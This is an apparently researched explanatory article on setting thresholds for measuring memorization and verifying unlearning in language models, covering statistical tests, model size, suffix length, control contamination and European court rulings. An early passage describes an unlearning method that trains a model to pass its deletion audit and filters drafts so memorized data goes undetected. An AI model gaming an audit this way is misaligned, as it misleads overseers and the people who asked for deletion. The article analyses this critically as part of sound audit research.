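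Their remedy is to train the model further until the deleted texts' score reaches a margin of 6, meaning the probability of a typical token has fallen by a factor of about 400. This makes the evidence easy to produce but weaker, because the company is training the model to pass the audit. The score also shows only that the deleted text has become less probable, and doesn't compare it with text the model never saw.

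The extra training made it easier for outsiders to tell which texts had been deleted. To hide this, Tiwary and colleagues have the original model draft each answer and reject drafts that the audit score would flag. This improves the results on their benchmarks, but the original model stays in use and retains everything it memorized. A good audit score would therefore be evidence that the answers were filtered, not that the texts were removed from the model.

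### Many sequences and many attacks

Errors add up when an evaluator tests many sequences, even if the error rate is acceptable for one. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a thousand unseen sequences produce ten false alarms on average.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm among $J$ sequences to $\delta$ by testing each sequence at a rate of $\delta/J$. A conformal test with $N$ controls can't test at a rate below $1/(N+1)$, so the correction works for at most $\delta(N+1)$ sequences. Cooper and colleagues calculate that their 5,000 controls would cover 250 sequences at $\delta = 5\%$ and only five at 0.1%. Covering all 5,000 of their Wikipedia passages at 0.1% would take about five million controls.

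The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has a more modest aim. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all sequences judged retained. The evaluator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r\,\delta}{J}$$

and judges the $r$ sequences with the lowest p-values to be retained. Suppose that ten sequences have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.048, 0.09, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and that $\delta$ is 10%. The fifth value is below its limit of 0.05 and all later values are above theirs, so five sequences count as retained. Bonferroni would accept only the two below 0.01, and an uncorrected test would accept six.

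Conformal p-values that share one set of controls are not independent. Cooper and colleagues cite a proof that the procedure still works with these p-values if the score is continuous and the unseen sequences being tested are independent of one another and of the controls. Top-k sampling doesn't give a continuous score, because many sequences tie at zero.

Both corrections make it harder to judge a sequence retained. That suits a researcher, but in a deletion audit it would let a company with more requests overlook more leaks. With "still retained" as the null hypothesis, the same corrections protect the people who made the requests. Bonferroni would then limit the chance of wrongly certifying even one sequence, which would take 4,999 canaries for 250 requests at 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg would limit the expected share of certificates that are wrong, which is more practical but gives each person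 who made a request less protection.

Testing one sequence in many ways has a similar effect. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in AI agents, which are language models that use tools. It searched six places for a supposedly deleted secret, including the agent's reasoning, tool results and final answer, and counted a leak if the secret appeared in any of them. When the secret was in the prompt or in a database the agent could search, the agent exposed it on 22% to 86% of queries, while the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, which test only what is in the model's parameters, detected no leaks. These secrets were outside the parameters, but that distinction would matter little to a person who had asked for deletion. If each of six checks had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate could reach 6%. Yu and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their comparisons.

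A very powerful attack can itself cause false alarms. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that adjust a model's numerical input directly instead of writing a prompt in words, and judged them "overly powerful" for verifying unlearning. When an attacker can tune the input until a given text comes out, the text may be coming from the tuned input rather than the model's memory. Running the same attack on text the model was never trained on would reveal this.

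### What the law asks

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considered when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must cover all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The opinion counts probabilistic extraction as a form of direct extraction, so one failed attempt with greedy decoding would be poor evidence of anonymity.

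According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the controller (the organization responsible for the data) has to show with evidence that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant. In statistical terms, the starting assumption is that the data can be extracted, which is close to the reversed null hypothesis. But the EDPB leaves the assessment to national authorities case by case and sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so an authority would still have to decide whether a 5% chance of extraction in 100,000 attempts is low enough. The opinion also concerns the anonymity of a whole model, so it doesn't directly establish when a company has fulfilled a single deletion request.

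The Munich regional court considered what models reproduce when it decided GEMA v OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes its finding that the song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", and adds that no deceptive prompting was needed to obtain them. The court saw no need to settle how memorization works in detail. It accepted that removing training data from a model is difficult but, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, still made providers responsible for preventing further infringements. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) wrote that the judgment was not yet final and that an appeal was very likely.

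The Suno judgment of 31 July 2026 concerned six well-known songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again relied on outputs from relatively simple prompts. A provider in Germany therefore has good reason to fear missed leaks, at least for text that ordinary users can obtain. Neither case involved a passage that scores higher than unseen text but would take billions of attempts to extract.

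Courts elsewhere have given providers less reason to worry. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the High Court in London rejected a claim by Getty Images against Stability AI, holding that a model's parameters are not an infringing copy because they don't contain or reproduce the works. In the US case Kadrey, according to Taylor Wessing, the court treated memorization only as a risk that the model would reproduce the books and so harm their market. The plaintiffs had the burden of proof and lost because they lacked evidence. A plaintiff with that burden needs a test with few false alarms, while a company that must satisfy a European data protection authority needs one with few missed leaks.

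## Whether a threshold carries over to other models and datasets

After deciding which errors to accept, an evaluator still has to choose a threshold to match. Some researchers set one threshold and apply it to every model, while others measure it again whenever the model or the text changes.

A fixed threshold is easy to use, makes results easy to compare, and is hard to adjust after the fact. Suppose a model's top prediction is still correct for 45% of the tokens in a deleted passage. The passage counts as retained if the threshold is the average for unseen novels, say 30%, but as forgotten if it is the average for unseen software licences, say 60%. A company that picks its own unseen text can pick licences, which a regulator could prevent by fixing the threshold at 30%.

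These advantages are smaller than they look. If the same threshold flags 1% of unseen text on one model and 20% on another, their results are not comparable. Fixing the procedure in advance prevents tuning as well as fixing the threshold does, and the conformal test already requires this. Scoring the controls also takes little compute for any score that uses teacher forcing, since 5,000 controls of 100 tokens come to only half a million tokens.

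An extraction limit carries over better than the other thresholds, since a given generation probability implies the same number of attempts on any model. A threshold that separates memory from predictability carries over less well because it depends on how well the model predicts text it has never seen.

### Better models predict unseen text better

Better language models give higher probabilities to the words that come next, in new documents as well as in their training data, so unseen text scores higher on them. For GPT-Neo, the average memorization accuracy (MA) of unseen text rose from 29.94% in the smallest model to 34.02% in the largest. An evaluator who kept the smallest model's threshold for the largest one would count an average unseen passage as retained.

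Cooper and colleagues saw the same trend in OLMo 2, using Wikipedia passages from after its training cutoff. Under top-k sampling with $k = 40$, the 7B model assigned a nonzero probability to 6.4% of the unseen 50-token suffixes, compared with 8.0% for the 13B model and 10.4% for the 32B model. Each share is the highest false-alarm rate an evaluator can choose for that model, because even a threshold of zero flags only suffixes with a nonzero probability. A target of 10% is therefore possible for the 32B model but not for the two smaller ones.

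To compare model sizes, the researchers sampled from the full vocabulary, which removes this limit, and set a separate threshold for each model at the same target false-alarm rate. The table shows the calibrated memorization rate for 50-token suffixes, calculated by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of training passages above the threshold.

| Target false-alarm rate | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
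|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

Better general prediction can't explain the increase with size, because each model's threshold already accounts for it. At the 0.1% target, the 13B model exceeds the 7B model by 0.94 percentage points (95% interval 0.64 to 1.27). The 32B model exceeds the 13B model by only 0.02 points (−0.31 to 0.35), a difference that could be due to chance. At targets of 0.33% and above, the 32B model clearly exceeds the 13B model.

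A claim that one model memorizes more than another therefore needs both a false-alarm rate and a suffix length. With 10-token suffixes and the 0.1% target, the 13B model had the highest rate, at 1.74%, while the other two were at 1.16% and 1.18%.

### Short suffixes need a higher threshold

At a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold for OLMo 2 32B under top-k sampling is 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because generation probability is a product that shrinks with every extra token. Taking the geometric mean per token removes that part:

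$$0.95^{1/10} \approx 0.995, \qquad 0.0000089^{1/50} \approx 0.79$$

If an evaluator used 79% per token as a universal threshold, a 10-token suffix would count as retained at a generation probability of only about 10%, whereas the threshold based on the controls is 95%.

The remaining gap arises because predictable stretches of ordinary text are usually short. Ten tokens can easily be the rest of a well-known name or a stock phrase, which any good model completes with near certainty. If one in a hundred ten-token stretches of unseen text were like this, and the stretches were independent, five in a row would occur once in ten billion times. They aren't fully independent, since a template can run for 50 tokens, but long predictable runs are still rare. A model can predict a memorized passage over many stretches in a row because it has learned what follows each one.

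Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model reproduced suffixes of 1 to 50 tokens from training passages and from unseen ones. With greedy decoding, it reproduced 65% of one-token suffixes from training passages and 58% of those from unseen passages. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. The gap was widest at about three tokens, where it was roughly 10 percentage points. But a test using that length would falsely flag about 22% of unseen suffixes as memorized.

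The pattern reverses when each length gets its own threshold. At a target of 0.1%, the share of training passages above the threshold rises from about 0.5% for one token to about 2.7% for 50. At a target of 10%, that share levels off at about 18% by around 25 tokens. Longer suffixes are therefore most useful to an evaluator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

Many researchers use 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as a minimum length. Cooper and colleagues criticize *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) for counting every run of five or more words as extracted without checking how often unseen text produces such runs. A minimum length is a sensible safeguard for prose, but it doesn't help with a phone number, which an evaluator can't make longer.

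A threshold of 0.95 derived from Wikipedia prose does not apply to phone numbers. A model that was not trained on a random seven-digit number should complete it correctly about once in ten million attempts, so even a probability of 1% would be strong evidence of memorization. Suitable controls would be other random numbers in the same format, placed after similar text.

### Court opinions, emails and patents

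The type of text affects how much unlearning a passage needs. Jang and colleagues unlearned sequences from one domain at a time on GPT-Neo 1.3B. The table gives their full results, with extraction likelihood (EL) before and after ten passes, averaged over five draws.

| Domain | EL before | EL after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 60.4% | 12.1% |
| Program code | 63.9% | 0.6% |
| Software licences | 75.8% | 0.0% |
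| Enron emails | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Books | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Web pages | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Patents | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Biomedical papers | 71.8% | 0.0% |

Starting EL doesn't explain why court opinions are different. Patents started at almost the same EL as court opinions but fell to zero, and emails also fell to zero despite starting highest. A fixed number of passes is a poor stopping rule because it would leave some court opinions extractable.

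Court opinions may need a different threshold. Their EL was 12.1%, about twice the threshold of 5.68%, but that threshold is an average over many kinds of text. Court opinions repeat citations and legal formulas, so a model might score well above 5.68% on opinions it never saw. If unseen opinions averaged 11%, the unlearning would have nearly succeeded, but if they averaged 2%, the EL would still be far too high. The eight-domain experiment can't show whether court opinions need their own threshold, because it includes no unseen text from each domain.

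There is better evidence that the choice of unseen text matters. When Lee and colleagues measured the MA threshold for GPT-Neo 1.3B on a different selection of unseen text, it was 21 percentage points higher than the original threshold. That is about five times the difference between the thresholds for the smallest and largest GPT-Neo models in the original experiment.

A threshold averaged over different kinds of text can cause both kinds of error at once. Suppose unseen licences have an average MA of 60%, unseen novels average 25%, and an evaluator samples them equally. The threshold is then 42.5%. A licence that the model has completely forgotten will probably count as retained, while a passage from a novel can score 40%, far above the average for unseen novels, and count as forgotten.

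### A separate threshold for each book

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book a model has memorized by taking a census, which scores the whole book instead of a sample. They chose four titles from Books3, a collection in the training data of Llama 3.1, and paired each with a book that the same author published after the training cutoff. In two of the pairs, both books belong to the same series, so they share characters as well as style.

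They scored each book in heavily overlapping 100-token passages, as in the extraction test on *The Da Vinci Code*. The threshold is the highest score of any passage in the later book, after removing quotations from older texts, rounded up to the next power of ten:

$$\tau_{\text{book}} = 10^{\left\lceil \log_{10} \max_{w} \mathrm{score}(w) \right\rceil}$$

Here $w$ ranges over the remaining passages of the later book. Rounding makes the test slightly stricter and avoids relying on the exact digits of such tiny numbers, which computers don't represent reliably.

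| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold, Llama 3.1 70B | Threshold, Llama 3.1 8B | Share of the book above the threshold, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | $10^{-22}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | $10^{-31}$ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-36}$ | 31.3% |
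| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | $10^{-26}$ | A single passage |

The larger model has the higher threshold for every pair, as expected from a better predictor, but the difference ranges from a factor of ten to a factor of a trillion. No simple correction for model size would therefore convert one column into the other. *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, yet its scores look just like those of the later book, so the census doesn't flag a book simply because the model trained on it.

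All these thresholds are far below the 0.0000089 for Wikipedia suffixes of the same length. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because the Wikipedia controls still included some training text, which raised that threshold. But the census uses the highest control score while the Wikipedia test used the fifth-highest, which should raise the book thresholds. Novels probably contain fewer long predictable runs than encyclopedia entries.

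The census threshold doesn't come with a false-alarm rate. Neighbouring passages share most of their text, so they aren't independent draws, and the ranking argument behind the conformal test doesn't apply. The threshold is also a maximum, so it depends on a single passage. A longer control book is more likely to contain a high-scoring passage, and one unusually predictable sentence could raise the threshold by several powers of ten.

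Cooper and colleagues partly address this by reporting how far a score exceeds its threshold, which they call the margin:

$$\Delta(s;\tau) = \log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{score}(s)}{\tau}$$

A margin of 5 means the score is 100,000 times the threshold. At that margin, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still count as memorized, so most of the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Margins are less useful for comparing suffixes of different lengths. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the largest possible margin above the Wikipedia threshold is about 5 for 50-token suffixes but only 0.02 for 10-token suffixes.

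They also applied the strictest of the four thresholds, $10^{-21}$, to every book, which can only reduce the amount of text that counts as memorized. This threshold is a million times *The Hunger Games*'s own, and the share of that book counted as memorized falls from 53.3% to no more than 46.4%. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the share falls by at most three percentage points.

A strict common threshold is therefore reasonable for proving memorization when no matching book is available, but it's less suitable for certifying deletion. A passage from *The Hunger Games* with a probability of $10^{-23}$ would count as forgotten, though it is at least 10,000 times more probable than any passage in the matched book. However, no user could extract such a passage by sampling.

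### Training text among the controls

A text published after the training cutoff may still contain passages that were in the training data. *Sunrise on the Reaping* came out in 2025, but it quotes *The Hunger Games* and repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Because the census uses the highest control score, one famous quotation could raise the threshold close to 1. Cooper and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search the web for the sources of the high-scoring passages, and they removed a passage only after a person had verified it.

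Wikipedia had the same problem, as 12 of the 5,000 controls from 2024 contained older text. Ten of these had some of the highest scores, and the other two scored zero and didn't affect the threshold. At the tightest possible false-alarm rate, about 0.02%, the threshold is the highest control score. Removing the 12 passages raised the calibrated memorization rate at that level from 0.44% to 3.06%. Roughly 154 of the 5,000 training passages then exceeded the threshold, up from 23.

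Cooper and colleagues call contamination conservative because it makes claims of memorization harder to support. In a deletion audit, however, contamination makes the test more lenient, because a higher threshold lets more retained text pass as forgotten. A company could therefore benefit from a careless choice of controls.

Cleaning the controls can make false alarms more frequent, because an evaluator who inspects only the highest scores may remove a passage that was new to the model, which lowers the threshold. Requiring evaluators to identify an earlier source for each passage they remove limits this risk. Cleaning isn't possible for very short suffixes, because nearly every run of one or two tokens appears somewhere in older text. Cooper and colleagues therefore kept all 5,000 controls when they compared suffix lengths.

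### Thresholds chosen by inspection

Researchers choose some thresholds by looking at a model's outputs or at a plot. They often vary the threshold afterwards to see whether the results change, but how useful this test is depends on the outcome it measures.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, trained chat models to keep their medical or mathematical abilities and forget everything else. Their system replaces the model's answer with a refusal whenever it judges that the model has forgotten how to respond to a prompt $x$. It generates 256 tokens, picks a random set $S$ of 32 positions, and compares the model's next-token probabilities $p_t$ with a uniform distribution $u$ over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

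$$\Delta(x) = \left|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, u) - \log V\right|$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. This $\Delta$ is unrelated to the margin above. They set the threshold at 5.0 and support it with examples of outputs judged forgotten, which were almost always gibberish.

The number is easy to misread as a distance from uniform output. The divergence from a uniform distribution equals $\log V$ minus the entropy $H$, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token. The formula therefore reduces to the average entropy:

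$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} H(p_t)$$

Higher entropy means the output is closer to uniform, so a prompt should count as forgotten when its output entropy is above 5.0. With natural logarithms, 5.0 corresponds to a choice among about 148 equally likely tokens. The maximum for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is 11.8, so output can exceed the threshold and still be far from uniform.

Sasaki and colleagues also tried thresholds of 1.0 and 3.0 on Llama 3.2 1B, and the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) stayed between 0.0% and 0.4%. This is weak evidence that the method is robust to the choice of threshold, because a badly placed threshold would barely change the success rate. If the threshold is too high, some gibberish reaches the user, which is unlikely to count as a successful attack. If it's too low, the system refuses ordinary medical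 questions, which the attack tests don't include. A better test would also count refusals of medical questions and cover the three other models on which Sasaki and colleagues used the same threshold.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kind of threshold. It classifies a memorized passage as recited if the training data contain at least six duplicates of it. Other memorized passages are classified as reconstructed if they follow a predictable template, such as a number sequence, and as recollected if they don't.

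They chose six duplicates by comparing how well Pythia 12B predicts memorized and unmemorized passages. The difference was largest at six and almost disappeared for highly duplicated passages. They also tested other small numbers and report that six did as well or better.

This threshold uses duplicate counts to sort text that the model has already memorized, so it can't be used to tell whether a passage has been forgotten. But it can stay the same across model sizes, because the number of duplicates in the training data doesn't depend on the model. Prashanth and colleagues could therefore compare sizes directly, and found that recollected passages grew from 4.49% of memorized text in the 70M model to 11.34% in the 12B model. Another dataset might need a different threshold, since theirs comes from one model trained on one deduplicated collection.

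To discount suffixes that are common after any prefix, the prior-aware ratio of Tiwari and colleagues divides a suffix's probability after its own prefix by its average probability after random prefixes. This ratio depends on both the model and its data. Suppose a suffix has a probability of 10% after its own prefix. In a varied dataset, its average after random prefixes might be 1 in a million, which gives a ratio of 100,000. In a dataset full of boilerplate, the average might be 1 in 1,000, which gives a ratio of only 100. Smaller models also tend to spread their probabilities more evenly, which compresses the ratios.

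This is why Tiwari and colleagues recompute the threshold for every model. Their sensitivity analysis shows that the count of memorized sequences doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. Confirming that the sequences above the threshold are really memorized would still require a check against unseen text or retrained models. They also warn that instruction tuning changes a model's probabilities, so their method of sampling random prefixes may give biased results for chat models.

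Even a check against unseen text doesn't automatically carry over to other models. Cooper and colleagues point out that Schwarzschild and colleagues checked their compression ratio for false positives only on Pythia models, but got their main results from Phi-1.5 and a chat version of Llama 2.

### What a report must state

Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to report how they selected and matched their controls and whether they removed contaminated ones. Another evaluator needs more information to reuse a threshold, and the table lists the main items, with values from Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia test as an example.

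| Item | Value in the Wikipedia test |
|---|---|
| Model and version | OLMo 2 32B, base model |
| Score and decoding method | Generation probability under top-k sampling, $k = 40$ |
| Prompt and tested text | 50-token prefix, 50-token suffix |
| Unseen text | 5,000 random passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024 |
| Known contamination | 12 passages, left in |
| Target false-alarm rate | 0.1% |
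| Threshold | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above the threshold | 2.74% |

A report on deletion should also include the rate of missed leaks, which requires scores for sequences that the model is known to retain. It should state whether the evaluator fixed the procedure before seeing any scores, and how many prompts and scoring methods they tried. Publishing every control score, not just the threshold, would let readers work out the result at a different false-alarm rate without running the model.

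The controls go out of date. Wikipedia entries from 2024 were not in OLMo 2's training data, which end in December 2023, but many of them are probably in the training data of a model trained in 2026. An evaluator can use the same procedure for that model, but has to collect newer passages and recompute the threshold.
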